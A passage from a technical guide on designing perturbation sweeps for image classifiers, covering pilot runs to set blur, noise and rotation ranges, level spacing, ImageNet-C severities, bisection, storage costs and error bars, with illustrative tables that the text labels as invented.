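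Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *PaRCE*, ran a more systematic pilot. They were developing a score for how far a robot can trust its image classifier, and wanted to check whether the score fell when accuracy did. They needed images on which the classifier did well, moderately and badly. Using three datasets (a lunar landscape, German speed limit signs and a park), each with its own classifier, they measured accuracy at 21 values of seven image properties: blurriness, brightness, contrast, noise, pixelation, saturation and sharpness. They sorted the results into high accuracy (0.9 to 1.0), medium (0.5 to 0.9) and low (below 0.5).

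Blurriness and sharpness often had little effect on accuracy, so Pohland and Tomlin dropped them. For each of the other five properties, they chose six values per dataset. The table shows the smallest and largest.

| Property | Lunar | Speed limit signs | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.5 to 3 | 0.25 to 5 | 0.25 to 3 |
| Contrast | 0.25 to 4 | 0.25 to 5 | 0.25 to 2 |
| Saturation | 0 to 25 | 0 to 16 | 0 to 10 |
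| Pixelation | 10 to 40 | 4 to 24 | 10 to 40 |
| Noise | 20 to 120 | 20 to 120 | 20 to 120 |

Only noise had the same range for every dataset. The top contrast value for the signs is two and a half times the park's, so a tester who used the park's range for the signs would miss much of the contrast range that Pohland and Tomlin considered worth testing.

Their results for blur also differ from those of Paul and colleagues, whose classifier lost accuracy even under slight blur. The strengths tested, the number of classes or the images could explain the difference. Whatever the cause, the difference is a good reason to run a new pilot for each combination of model and dataset. Before dropping a perturbation as harmless, the tester should also raise it to the human limit or the strongest level expected in use, since a flat curve may only mean that the pilot stopped at too low a strength.

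The three bands sort levels quickly but are too coarse to set a range on their own. The lowest band includes both a model with 45% accuracy and one that is guessing, so it doesn't show where further levels stop being useful. Fixed bands also don't suit every model. A classifier with 85% clean accuracy would probably have no levels in the top band.

### Choosing from ready-made severities

A tester who uses ImageNet-C doesn't set parameter values but can still use a pilot to choose among its five severities. *SwordBench* includes a heatmap for this purpose. It shows how much accuracy CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, lost under each of 19 perturbations at five severities. Accuracy started to fall visibly at severity 3 under Gaussian noise and at severity 4 under shot noise. The researchers chose severity 4 for both.

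The researchers needed a clear loss in accuracy because of how they measured steering, which here means editing a model's internal representation of an image to undo the effect of the noise. One of their main metrics is the accuracy loss that remains after steering, divided by the loss the perturbation caused. If noise lowers accuracy by 20 points and steering recovers 5, the result is 0.75. If noise lowers accuracy by only half a point, a few images can swing the result from 0 to 2. The researchers also compared the losses across their other models and found them consistent only for these two perturbations. This check is useful, although the main results table reports shot noise and glass blur instead.

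*SwordBench* excluded severity 5 because the object was often hidden in the images. A tester who looked only at the heatmap might have picked that severity because it caused the largest losses.

Studies of models that adapt during testing still use severity 5 by default. *Not Every Correction Helps* (2026), for example, uses it for all 15 main perturbations, with 5,000 images for each. Using the same severity doesn't make the 15 tests equally hard.

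### Calibrating to a target accuracy

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem when they studied adapting models over long periods. The usual test runs the model through all 15 perturbations at severity 5, one after another. Ordinary accuracy varies considerably between perturbations, so a falling score could mean that the model is getting worse or that it has reached a harder perturbation. Press and colleagues therefore adjusted the perturbation strengths until a reference model had the same accuracy throughout.

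For a single perturbation, this means choosing the tested parameter value c that minimises

|A_ref(c) − t|

where A_ref(c) is the reference model's accuracy at c and t is the target. Press and colleagues first filled in the gaps between ImageNet-C's severities, which gave them settings from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. They applied two perturbations to each image, so that one could fade out while the next faded in. They then ran a fixed ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs at every combination of settings, more than 463 million perturbed images in all. A tester who calibrates one perturbation at a time needs far fewer, because 21 settings with 5,000 images each come to 105,000.

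The researchers set accuracy targets of 34%, 17% and 2% for the easy, medium and hard versions of their benchmark. To move from one perturbation to the next, they repeatedly weakened the first or strengthened the second by 0.25, whichever kept accuracy closer to the target. In the finished benchmark, the ResNet-50 averaged 34.1%, 17.3% and 1.5%, close to the targets.

The target accuracy applies only to the reference model. Nine networks, including the ResNet-50, scored between 12.2% and 47.8% on the medium version. Every network faced the same kinds and strengths of perturbation, so this spread reflects the differences that a comparison should reveal. On the hard version, the reference model already scores close to zero, so weaker models have much less room to differ. For an ordinary sweep, a target near the middle of the accuracy drop is more informative, because other models can score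 clearly above or below it.

### A pilot for blur, worked through

The following procedure works for most perturbations that have an adjustable strength:

1. Set aside a few hundred labelled images that won't appear in the main sweep, with every class represented.
2. Run them through the full pipeline at the no-change setting to get the clean accuracy.
3. Decide what will count as the start of the fall and as the guessing level.
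4. Start with a weak perturbation and double its strength until accuracy reaches the guessing level.
5. Add levels between the last strength before the fall and the first one after it. Do the same where the curve is steepest and where it levels off.
6. Compare the strongest levels with the human limit and the operating conditions.
7. Write down the range, and don't change it once the main sweep has started.

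Suppose the classifier has ten equally common classes and the tester uses 300 pilot images, blurred after resizing to 224 pixels. The tester marks the start of the fall when accuracy is at least 5 points below accuracy on the unblurred images, because with 300 images a loss of one or two points could easily be chance. Accuracy within 5 points of 10% counts as guessing. The numbers in the table are invented.

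| Blur width σ (pixels) | Stage | Correct out of 300 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clean | 252 | 84% |
| 0.5 | Doubling | 249 | 83% |
| 1 | Doubling | 246 | 82% |
| 1.5 | Added | 234 | 78% |
| 2 | Doubling | 216 | 72% |
| 3 | Added | 165 | 55% |
| 4 | Doubling | 126 | 42% |
| 8 | Doubling | 54 | 18% |
| 12 | Added | 36 | 12% |
| 16 | Doubling | 30 | 10% |

In the doubling stage, accuracy is still close to the clean figure at 1 pixel of blur and 12 points below it at 2. The extra level at 1.5 narrows the start of the fall to between 1 and 1.5 pixels. Accuracy falls fastest between 2 and 3 pixels, where it drops 17 points, and reaches the guessing level between 8 and 12. The pilot takes 3,000 predictions in total.

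If a check with colleagues puts the human limit at 10 pixels of blur, the main sweep should run from 0 to 10. This check comes after the model runs so that colleagues only need to judge images near the top of the range. If the camera could never produce a blur above 5 pixels, it would be better to end the sweep slightly above 5, even though accuracy keeps falling beyond that level.

The tester can also use the same table to estimate the level that produces a target accuracy. For a target of 50%, the width is between 3 pixels (55%) and 4 pixels (42%). A straight line between these points gives 3 + 5/13, or about 3.4 pixels. The tester should then test the model at that width, because the real curve may not be straight.

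Bracketing works only if accuracy keeps falling as the perturbation gets stronger, which may not happen with rotation. Turning a square image by 45 degrees leaves blank corners and some blur from interpolation, but turning it by exactly 90 degrees can avoid both. Some objects also look much the same after a quarter or half turn, so accuracy may recover. Evenly spaced pilot angles are therefore safer than repeatedly doubling the angle.

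### Why ranges fitted to one model make comparisons unfair

A range fitted to the model under test describes that model well, but it can hide the difference between two models. Suppose the tester pilots models A and B separately and gives each a range that ends where its accuracy has fallen to 40%. Model B tolerates exactly twice as much blur as model A. In this invented example, both get the same average score:

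| Model | Blur widths tested (pixels) | Accuracy at each width | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, own range | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 78%, 70%, 56%, 40% | 61% |
| B, own range | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 78%, 70%, 56%, 40% | 61% |
| B, A's range | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 79%, 78%, 75%, 70% | 75.5% |

Setting a separate range for each classifier cancels out the difference that the test should measure. Pohland and Tomlin avoided this problem because they compared ways of scoring confidence, not classifiers. For each dataset, they tested all the scoring methods on the same classifier at the same perturbation levels.

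Testing every model at the same levels corrects the comparison in the table, but the tester still has to choose which model's pilot run sets those levels. If model A's pilot sets them, the sweep stops at 4 pixels, before model B has lost much accuracy. A fixed reference model outside the comparison is a more neutral choice. If the reference model is also being compared, its own score is not very informative. For example, the ResNet-50 in *RDumb* scored about 17% on the medium version because Press and colleagues had chosen the strengths to produce that score.

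Even an outside reference model can favour some models over others. If it handles blur well but noise badly, calibrating both to 50% accuracy produces heavy blur and only mild noise. A competing model with the opposite strengths will then do well on the noise and very badly on the blur. Setting the levels by the average accuracy of several different networks makes them less dependent on one network's weaknesses. The tester can also compare the blur width at which each model falls to a given accuracy. For example, model A might fall to 40% at 4 pixels and model B at 8. This comparison doesn't depend on the reference, provided the range is wide enough for every model to fall to that accuracy.

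Reference models also go out of date. Press and colleagues chose a ResNet-50 partly because they considered AlexNet, the older network that earlier work used to adjust scores, less relevant to current models. ResNet-50 is now dated too, but *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) still uses their benchmark, whose strengths reflect what was difficult for a ResNet-50. Recalibrating with a newer network would change the images, so old and new scores could not be compared directly. It is usually better to keep the existing levels, and to add stronger ones if newer models barely lose accuracy.

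Using the same images for the pilot and the main sweep introduces a different bias. If the tester picks a level because accuracy looked unusually low there, part of that low result may be due to chance in those 300 images, and only new images would give an independent result. Press and colleagues took their 5,000 calibration images from the same set of 50,000 that supplies the benchmark, so about one image in ten could appear in both. They also cropped and flipped the benchmark images at random, and the effect on their results is probably small. The bias would be much larger for a tester who had only 500 images in total and reused the pilot images.

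The tester should fix the limits before seeing any results from the main sweep. Otherwise they may be tempted to end the range at 5 pixels because a model they favour fails at 6. If the main sweep shows that the range was too narrow, the tester can add levels for every model and mark them as later additions, but shouldn't remove any. When a team tests successive versions of its own classifier, the first version's pilot can set the range, but later versions need to run at those same levels, or the team won't know whether the classifier has improved or the test has become easier.

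## How small should the steps be, and how should they be spaced?

Once a pilot run has given a range, such as blur from 0 to 10 pixels or rotation from −30 to 30 degrees, the tester chooses where to put the levels inside it. Smaller steps show more of the response curve but need more predictions, and steps below a certain size only produce copies of the same image.

### The smallest step that changes the image

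Parameters such as angles can vary continuously, but an 8-bit image stores whole-number values at fixed pixel positions, so a very small step may not change the image. Adding 80.2 grey levels, for example, gives the same image after rounding as adding 80. The smallest useful step is therefore one grey level for this kind of brightness change and one pixel for shifts without interpolation.

Pei and colleagues applied this argument to twelve kinds of image change and built a tool, VeriVis, that lists every parameter value worth testing. In a rotation, each pixel moves along an arc around the centre of the image as the angle grows. If the software moves pixels to the nearest grid position, a pixel stays at one position until its arc crosses the halfway line to the next, and then it jumps. VeriVis calculates the angle of every jump for every pixel and sorts these angles. No pixel jumps between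 two neighbouring angles on the list, so all the angles in that gap give the same image and need only one test.

The table shows the largest number of values the tool has to check for one 224-pixel image. The times are averages per image for VGG-19, a large network for its time, on a laptop with a graphics processor.

| Change | Range | Values to check | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average smoothing | kernel of 2 to 10 pixels | 9 | 1.4 |
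| Brightness (adding a constant) | −100 to 100 grey levels | 200 | 5.0 |
| Shift | up to 10 pixels | 400 | 8.6 |
| Contrast (multiplying) | 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 | 225.3 |
| Rotation | −2 to 2 degrees | 95,496 | 714.5 |
| Scaling | 0.99 to 1.01 | 244,036 | 1,798.9 |

The paper's introduction gives 95,496 rotations for a 299-pixel image, but its results table gives 225,552 for that size and 95,496 for 224 pixels. A rough count supports the table. In a 224-pixel image, a pixel is on average 56 pixels from the centre both horizontally and vertically, so a turn of 4 degrees takes it across about eight halfway lines between pixels. The image's 50,176 pixels therefore make about 390,000 jumps. Pixels a quarter turn apart jump at the same angles, so there are just under 100,000 distinct angles.

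These angles are about 0.00004 degrees apart on average, assuming nearest-neighbour rotation. With bilinear interpolation, pixel values change gradually with the angle, so the rounded image changes more often and the list would be longer.

If a classifier gives the same top answer at all 95,496 angles as it does for the upright photograph, this proves that it gives that answer at every angle between −2 and 2 degrees. The proof holds only for that photograph, classifier and rotation routine. It does not show that the answer is right, because Pei and colleagues compare each answer with the classifier's own answer for the original image. A network that labels a cat "dog" at every angle would therefore pass.

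Proving this for a whole test set would take far too long. At 714.5 seconds per image, 50,000 photographs would take 413 days and 4.8 billion predictions, and the result would cover only four degrees of tilt. Newer hardware would be faster, but the proof would still need over a thousand times as many predictions as ImageNet-C. Pei and colleagues ran most of their checks on ten images. They tested all 100,000 images in their ImageNet test set only for four changes, such as mirroring, that have three or four values each. One network, MobileNet, kept the same prediction at every value for 28.5% to 34.6% of the images, depending on the change.

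A response curve doesn't need this kind of guarantee. In the ten-image check, a ResNet-50's prediction changed at about 10% of the rotations on average. Testing a few hundred randomly chosen angles would have estimated that share to within about 3 percentage points.

### When very small steps are useful

Small steps are worthwhile when the tester wants to know whether a classifier's predictions change between nearly identical images, as they might between frames of a video. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, for this purpose. It turns each photograph into sequences of more than 30 frames that differ only slightly. In one sequence, the image moves sideways by one pixel per frame. They used only ten perturbations to limit the size of the dataset.

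The main measure is the flip probability, the share of neighbouring frames for which the classifier's top answer changes:

FP = (1 / (m(n − 1))) · Σ 1[f(xⱼ) ≠ f(xⱼ₋₁)]

Here m is the number of sequences, n is the number of frames in each, and the sum covers every pair of neighbouring frames. For noise, where the frames have no natural order, the sum instead pairs each later frame with the clean first one.

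The flip probability depends on the step size. A classifier that changes its answer three times in 30 steps has a flip probability of 0.10. If the tester halves the step size and the same three changes occur over 60 steps, the flip probability drops to 0.05. Flip probabilities are therefore comparable only between tests with the same steps. A sequence also can't replace a sweep, because in most sequences each frame is an altered copy of the previous one, and the alterations accumulate.

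### How much can happen between two levels?

In an ordinary sweep, the step size depends on how steep the curve is and how precisely the tester needs to know it. Let L be the most that accuracy can change per unit of the parameter, and let h be the step size. Any point between two levels is at most h/2 from the nearer one, so its accuracy differs from that level's by at most

Lh/2

Suppose accuracy changes by at most 5 percentage points per degree, and the tester wants to know the whole curve to within 2 points. With steps of h degrees, the error between tested levels is at most 5h/2 points, so the largest acceptable step is 0.8 degrees. A sweep from −30 to 30 degrees would then need 76 levels instead of the seven in the original rotation example.

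Few curves need such small steps across the whole range. A classifier that starts at 80% accuracy and loses 5 points per degree reaches zero after 16 degrees, so only a short part of the range can be that steep. The tester can use 0.8-degree steps in the steep part and wider ones elsewhere.

Testers usually join neighbouring points with a straight line. If the line has a slope of s, the true curve can differ from it by at most

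(L² − s²)h / (2L)

In the rotation example, the line falls by 0.2 points per degree between 0 and 10 degrees and by 1 point per degree between 20 and 30. If L is 1.5, the largest possible error is 7.4 points in the first interval and 4.2 in the second. The flatter interval is less certain because accuracy could drop and recover within it without affecting either end. In the steeper interval, the measured fall accounts for more of the change that L permits, so accuracy can deviate less from the line.

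If accuracy only ever falls as the perturbation gets stronger, however, accuracy at 5 degrees must be between 80% and 78%, the values at 0 and 10 degrees, whatever L is. The intervals with large drops are then the uncertain ones, so they are the ones to divide further.

### Estimating the steepness from a pilot

Estimating L as the steepest slope between neighbouring pilot levels often gives too low a value, because that slope is an average and part of the curve between the levels may be steeper. In the invented blur pilot, accuracy was 72% at 2 pixels and 42% at 4 pixels, an average loss of 15 points per pixel. The extra level at 3 pixels split this into losses of 17 and 13 points, which raised the estimate to 17 points per pixel. More levels between 2 and 3 pixels could raise it again.

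Chance can make the estimated slope too high when levels are very close together. If two levels are 0.1 pixels apart and their accuracies differ by 1 point by chance, the slope appears to be 10 points per pixel. Pilot levels are worth adding only while the drops in accuracy between them are clearly larger than the random variation.

I would plan with 1.5 to 2 times the pilot's estimate of L, then recalculate the slopes after the main sweep. If a slope exceeds the assumed L, the steps in that part of the range were too wide for the intended precision.

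### Ways of spacing the levels

Equal steps are the simplest choice and work well for rotation over a modest range. Geometric spacing, which multiplies each level by a constant factor, suits parameters such as blur width, where going from 1 to 2 pixels can matter much more than going from 9 to 10. The tester can also choose levels so that each step changes the image by the same measured amount, or lowers the classifier's accuracy by the same amount.

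The table applies three of these methods to the invented blur pilot, with five levels up to 10 pixels. The accuracies are linearly interpolated between the pilot results. The largest drop is the biggest fall in accuracy from one level to the next, counting the fall from the clean accuracy of 84% to the first level.

| Spacing | Blur widths (pixels) | Accuracy at each | Largest drop between neighbours | Plain average |
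|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 72%, 42%, 30%, 18%, 15% | 30 points | 35% |
| Geometric | 1, 1.8, 3.2, 5.6, 10 | 82%, 75%, 53%, 32%, 15% | 22 points | 51% |
| Equal accuracy loss | 2.1, 2.9, 4.0, 6.2, 10 | 70%, 56%, 43%, 29%, 15% | 14 points | 43% |

Equal steps put three of the five levels at 6 pixels or more, where accuracy can drop little further. Spacing by accuracy loss spreads the levels evenly over the drop in accuracy, but its lowest level is 2.1 pixels, so it misses the start of the drop at 1 to 1.5 pixels. Its levels are also fitted to one classifier, so comparing models would require levels based on a reference model or on the images themselves.

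The plain average in the last column varies from 35% to 51%, even though the classifier and the range are the same in all three rows, because the methods put different numbers of levels in the easy part of the range. Using the area under the curve avoids most of this variation. To calculate it, the tester joins the points with straight lines, starting at the clean accuracy, and divides the area under the lines by the width of the range. The three methods then give 42%, 44% and 43%.

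To space the steps by image change, the tester first perturbs a sample of photographs at many strengths and measures how much they change, then picks the parameter values that divide the total change into equal parts. Shen and colleagues' scale of visual change is one way to measure the change for perturbations that don't move the object.

Without such a measurement, numbered severities can be very uneven. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* includes measurements of how much several perturbations changed photographs from COCO, a standard collection. One of its measures gave these values:

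| Perturbation | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.081 | 0.202 | 0.393 |
| Fog | 0.296 | 0.473 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.63 |
| Jitter | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.580 |

The first two blur severities hardly changed the photographs, and nearly half of the total change came in the last step. Almost half of the damage from fog came at severity 1. The five jitter severities were practically identical on all three measures in the study, so a flat response curve for jitter would only show that the tester had run nearly the same level five times.

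The unit matters as well as the spacing. In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) tested models that count people in photographs of crowds. The same blur does more harm when the heads are small and close together, so Hasan and Peng set the length of the motion blur relative to the typical distance between neighbouring heads in each image. A tester whose objects vary widely in size could similarly set blur as a fraction of the object's width.

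### The spacing in ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C has no single spacing rule. The values below come from yamle, a Python library with an adapted copy of the benchmark's code, and apply to images larger than 64 pixels. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the same values for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and contrast.

| Perturbation | Parameter | No change | Severities 1 to 5 |
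|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 |
| Brightness | amount added to the HSV value channel | 0 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |
| Gaussian blur | σ in pixels | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| Defocus blur | radius in pixels | 0 | 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Contrast | multiplier | 1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 |
| Saturation | multiplier | 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 2, 5, 20 |

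Gaussian noise grows by a factor of 1.44 to 1.5 at each step, so its spacing is close to geometric. Brightness rises in equal steps. Gaussian blur does too, except that its last step is twice as large as the others.

Sometimes the pattern appears only after a change of unit. The shot noise settings are 60, 25, 12, 5 and 3, which represent the amount of light each pixel receives, so lower numbers mean more noise. For a mid-grey pixel, they correspond to standard deviations of about 0.09, 0.14, 0.20, 0.32 and 0.41, which also grow by a fairly steady factor, between 1.3 and 1.55, at each step.

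The step from the clean image to severity 1 is often the widest. Contrast drops from 1 to 0.4 and defocus goes from 0 to a radius of 3 pixels, so a classifier could start to fail well before severity 1 and the benchmark would not show where. Even when the benchmark has levels on both sides of the point where accuracy starts to fall, it locates that point only roughly. In *SwordBench*, CLIP's accuracy falls visibly from severity 3 under Gaussian noise, so the decline starts somewhere between 31 and 46 grey levels of noise. An engineer who needs a more precise figure has to add levels in between.

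Saturation is a special case because severities 1 and 2 reduce the colour, while severities 3 to 5 increase it, and severities 4 and 5 also add a constant. Accuracy plotted against severity therefore isn't a response curve for one parameter. Separate curves for weaker and stronger colour would be clearer.

The same severity rank can also be a different strength at different image sizes. In yamle's code, severity 3 of Gaussian blur is σ = 3 for large images and σ = 0.7 for images of 32 pixels or less. Those values are 1.3% of the width of a 224-pixel image and 2.2% of the width of a 32-pixel one.

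### Finding a threshold by bisection

If the tester needs only one number, such as the angle at which accuracy falls below 60%, bisection finds it with far fewer levels than a full sweep. The tester starts with one angle where accuracy is above the threshold and one where it is below, tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the crossing, and repeats.

Suppose accuracy is above 60% at 0 degrees and below it at 60 degrees, and the true crossing is at 23.2 degrees. The tests go like this:

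| Test | Angle (degrees) | Accuracy | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | below 60% | 0 to 30 |
| 2 | 15 | above | 15 to 30 |
| 3 | 22.5 | above | 22.5 to 30 |
| 4 | 26.25 | below | 22.5 to 26.25 |
| 5 | 24.38 | below | 22.5 to 24.38 |
| 6 | 23.44 | below | 22.5 to 23.44 |
| 7 | 22.97 | above | 22.97 to 23.44 |

Each test halves the interval, so seven tests narrow a 60-degree interval to 60/2⁷, or about 0.47 degrees. A grid with half-degree steps would take about 120 tests. Tilts in the other direction need a separate search.

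If the classifier loses 1 point of accuracy per degree near the crossing and the tester uses 1,000 images, a different set of 1,000 could easily move the measured accuracy by 1.5 points, and the crossing by 1.5 degrees. The interval is already down to 1.9 degrees after five tests, so the last two may do little to locate the crossing for images in general, though they locate it more exactly for these images.

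Bisection also assumes that accuracy crosses the threshold only once. If this classifier also dipped below 60% between 8 and 12 degrees, none of the seven tests would fall in that range, and the tester would wrongly report that accuracy stays above 60% up to about 23 degrees.

### Does accuracy only fall?

*VLM-RobustBench* calls the assumption that stronger distortion makes images harder "severity monotonicity". Its best-known result compares two different perturbations. Across nine models that answer questions about images, low-severity glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, while high-severity darkening lowered them by only 1.6. This comparison can't refute the assumption, because it doesn't show whether scores ever rise as either perturbation gets stronger.

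Better evidence comes from cases in which a perturbation raised accuracy. One model that Xu and colleagues tested answered 58% of questions about bird photographs correctly with clean images, 64% with Gaussian noise and 66% with zoom blur. These gains may be luck, because the dataset may have only 50 questions. Every accuracy they report for it is a multiple of 2%, which is consistent with that number. If so, the largest gain is four more correct answers.

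The same thing happened with the small model Qwen3-VL-4B on a larger test of 532 difficult exam-style questions. According to the figures in *VLM-RobustBench*, it was on average about half a point more accurate with perturbed images than with clean ones. It scored 31.5% with clean images and only 7.1 points less with no images. When the images contribute so little, degrading them is unlikely to lower accuracy much, and small random changes can move the curve in either direction. An ordinary image classifier has only the image to use, so this result probably has little bearing on sweeps of classifiers.

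Results for individual photographs are much less regular than averages. When Pei and colleagues checked every setting for single images, MobileNet's prediction changed for every smoothing kernel above a certain size, but the brightness settings that changed it followed no obvious pattern. Similarly, Engstrom and colleagues had found that the rotation angles at which an image was misclassified often formed separate ranges. Averaging over many images smooths out most of this irregularity, so bisection is safer for studying a classifier's overall accuracy than for finding where it starts to misclassify one photograph.

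Some published curves can't show whether accuracy ever rises as a perturbation gets stronger. Shen and colleagues, for example, fitted curves that could only go down, which would have hidden any rise in their data. It seems reasonable to expect average accuracy to fall as blur or noise increases, but to check before relying on it. I wouldn't rely on it for rotation over a wide range, because objects can look normal again after a half turn.

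### Adding levels where they are needed

A good compromise is to test a coarse grid of evenly spaced levels over the whole range, then bisect only the intervals where accuracy crosses the threshold. With a 10-degree grid, five more tests narrow a crossing to about 0.3 degrees. The grid would catch any wide dip, and the Lh/2 bound limits the depth of a narrow one. If L is 1.5 points per degree, accuracy between two grid levels can't be more than 7.5 points below that of the nearer level.

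The same idea works for a whole curve. After the coarse grid, the tester finds the two neighbouring levels with the largest difference in accuracy, adds a level halfway between them, and repeats until no difference exceeds a chosen limit, such as 5 points. In the rotation example, the first new level would be at 25 degrees, because the 10-point drop between 20 and 30 degrees is the largest. This spaces the levels at roughly equal losses of accuracy, and the tester doesn't need to know the curve in advance. Like bisection, it can miss changes between two neighbouring levels with similar accuracies, because it never adds a level between them.

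A Gaussian process is a more formal way to choose the next level. This statistical model treats the response curve as one of many possible smooth curves. From the levels tested so far, it calculates an estimate and a standard deviation for every level in between. The tester has to specify how closely the accuracies at two levels c and c′ are related, often with the formula

k(c, c′) = s² · exp(−(c − c′)² / (2ℓ²))

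where s is how much accuracy typically varies and ℓ is the distance over which it stays similar. Suppose s is 10 points, ℓ is 10 degrees and random variation is negligible. Halfway between two tested levels 20 degrees apart, the standard deviation is 5.9 points. If the levels are 10 degrees apart, it is 1.7 points.

With s and ℓ fixed, the standard deviation depends only on where the earlier levels are, not on the accuracies measured there, so always testing where it is largest would produce a nearly even grid. To find where accuracy crosses a threshold of 60%, it is better to choose a level whose accuracy could plausibly be on either side of it. A level with an estimate of 62% and a standard deviation of 3 points is a better choice than one with 75% and 6 points, because the second is almost certainly above the threshold.

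The formula assumes the curve is equally smooth everywhere, but many accuracy curves are flat at first and then drop quickly. Near such a drop, the calculated uncertainty can be much too small. For a single perturbation with a dozen levels, halving the largest gap is easier and probably about as good. A Gaussian process is more useful when each run takes a lot of compute or when several parameters vary at once.

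If an adaptive method adds blur levels around 3 pixels for model A and around 6 pixels for model B, both models should run at all of those levels before their results are compared.

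## How many images, and how much computing and storage, does a sweep need?

The number of predictions, also called inferences, in a set of separate sweeps is the number of images multiplied by the total number of levels. For example, sweeping blur, brightness and rotation at 21 levels each gives 63 levels, which takes 630,000 predictions for 10,000 images. If each sweep includes the no-change setting, the classifier processes the same clean images three times, so running them only once saves 20,000 predictions.

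A graphics processor that classifies 1,000 images per second would finish the 630,000 predictions in about ten minutes, while a small device that classifies 20 per second would need almost nine hours. Because speed varies with hardware, the number of predictions is a better measure than running time for comparing test designs.

### What to store

The storage a sweep needs depends almost entirely on whether the tester keeps the perturbed images.

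| What the tester keeps | Bytes per prediction | Total for 630,000 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed colour image, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 95 GB |
| Scores for 1,000 classes, as 32-bit numbers | 4,000 | 2.5 GB |
| Predicted label and its confidence | 8 | 5 MB |

The label and confidence are enough to draw a response curve. With the full scores, the tester can also calculate top-5 accuracy later or see which other classes scored high. Storing only the five highest-scoring classes and their scores takes about 25 MB and covers most of these uses.

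Each result needs the identifier of its original image, whatever else the tester keeps. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, give an example with two images and a system that accepts only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8. Both clean answers are correct, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6. After the perturbation, one answer is correct at 0.6 and the other is wrong at 0.8. If the image that started at 0.9 is now correct at 0.6, the system has stopped accepting a right answer for that image. If it is now wrong at 0.8, the system has replaced an accepted right answer with an accepted error. Accuracy is 50% in both cases, so the tester needs matched records to distinguish them.

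The confidence in the correct class is also worth storing, and adds only 2.5 MB. It differs from the confidence in the model's top answer when the model is wrong. Wei and colleagues averaged it over 18 synthetic perturbations to choose which photographs to test with a real camera. The 20% of photographs ranked riskiest by this average accounted for 67% of the failures when a camera rephotographed the images from a screen under mild conditions. Choosing by confidence on the clean images found 58% of the failures.

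### Storing images or generating them on demand

A tester can save every perturbed image before running the model, or perturb each image in memory and discard it after the prediction. Saved images guarantee that every model gets identical inputs, even years later, and are easy to inspect when a result looks odd. Generating images on demand avoids storing the 95 GB and makes it simple to add levels, but the tester must be able to recreate the same images.

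Random perturbations are the main obstacle to testing every model on the same images. Zimmerli and colleagues generated colour changes inside each model's preprocessing code and drew a new random strength for every image. With this setup, two models get different images unless the code fixes the random seed, the number from which a program derives its random values. Setting one seed at the start of the script isn't enough, because a different batch size or number of parallel processes can change which random values each image gets. It is safer to derive a separate seed for each image from its identifier and the name of the perturbation.

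A library update that alters rounding or interpolation may also produce slightly different images from the same seed and settings. Besides recording the library version, the tester can store a checksum for every image, a short code calculated from its pixel values. At 32 bytes each, 630,000 checksums take about 20 MB. A mismatch is a reason to compare the images, though the difference may be minor, since different graphics processors may round a few pixels differently.

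Generating images on demand also means perturbing them again for every model. Arif and colleagues compared the time spent on perturbing and on inference in four image tasks and one text task. The ratio ranged from 0.09 to 76.7, and inference took longer in three of the five tasks. They expect inference to take up a larger share of the time with larger models, because the time needed to perturb an image doesn't depend on the model.

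Suppose a tester compares five models and measures time in units of one model's inference run. If perturbing the images takes 0.2 units, generating them separately for each model takes 5 × 1.2 = 6 units in total, and generating them once takes 5.2. If perturbing takes 76.7 units, the totals are 388.5 and 81.7. The tester can save this time without storing the images by passing each batch through all five models while it is in memory, but testing a sixth model later would mean generating the images again.

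Compression reduces storage but can change the test. A lossless format such as PNG preserves every pixel, though it saves little space on noisy images. JPEG saves much more but adds a second perturbation. It also affects some levels more than others, because it discards fine detail, which noise adds and heavy blur has already removed. The model therefore receives slightly weaker noise than the labeled level. Saving the clean images at the same JPEG quality makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove this uneven effect. Lossless files or on-demand generation are better unless the deployed camera produces JPEGs itself.

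I would generate the images on demand for a sweep of one product and store them for a benchmark that other teams will use. In both cases, saving a few examples from each level helps people check what the model received.

### How precise is an accuracy figure?

The accuracy at each level is an estimate, because another set of images from the same source would give a slightly different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard calculation for tests of language models, and it applies to image classifiers unchanged. For an accuracy p on N independent images, the standard error is

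SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

The 95% margin is 1.96 times this figure. About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the accuracy the model would have on an unlimited supply of such images.

| Images per level | 95% margin at 80% accuracy | 95% margin at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 points | 9.8 points |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 3.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.8 points | 1.0 points |
| 50,000 | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |

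Using ten times as many images reduces the margin of error by a factor of only about 3.2. At 80% accuracy, a margin of 1 percentage point requires about 6,150 images.

The same number of images gives much less precision for individual classes. With 10,000 images spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each class has ten, and the margin for a class with 80% accuracy is about 25 percentage points. If a tester wants a separate curve for "screw missing", the margin for that curve depends on the number of images in that class.

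The formula also fails near 0% and 100% accuracy. If a model classifies all 300 images correctly, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, although the model's true error rate could be about 1%. The Wilson interval, which most statistics packages include, works better in these cases.

### When images are related

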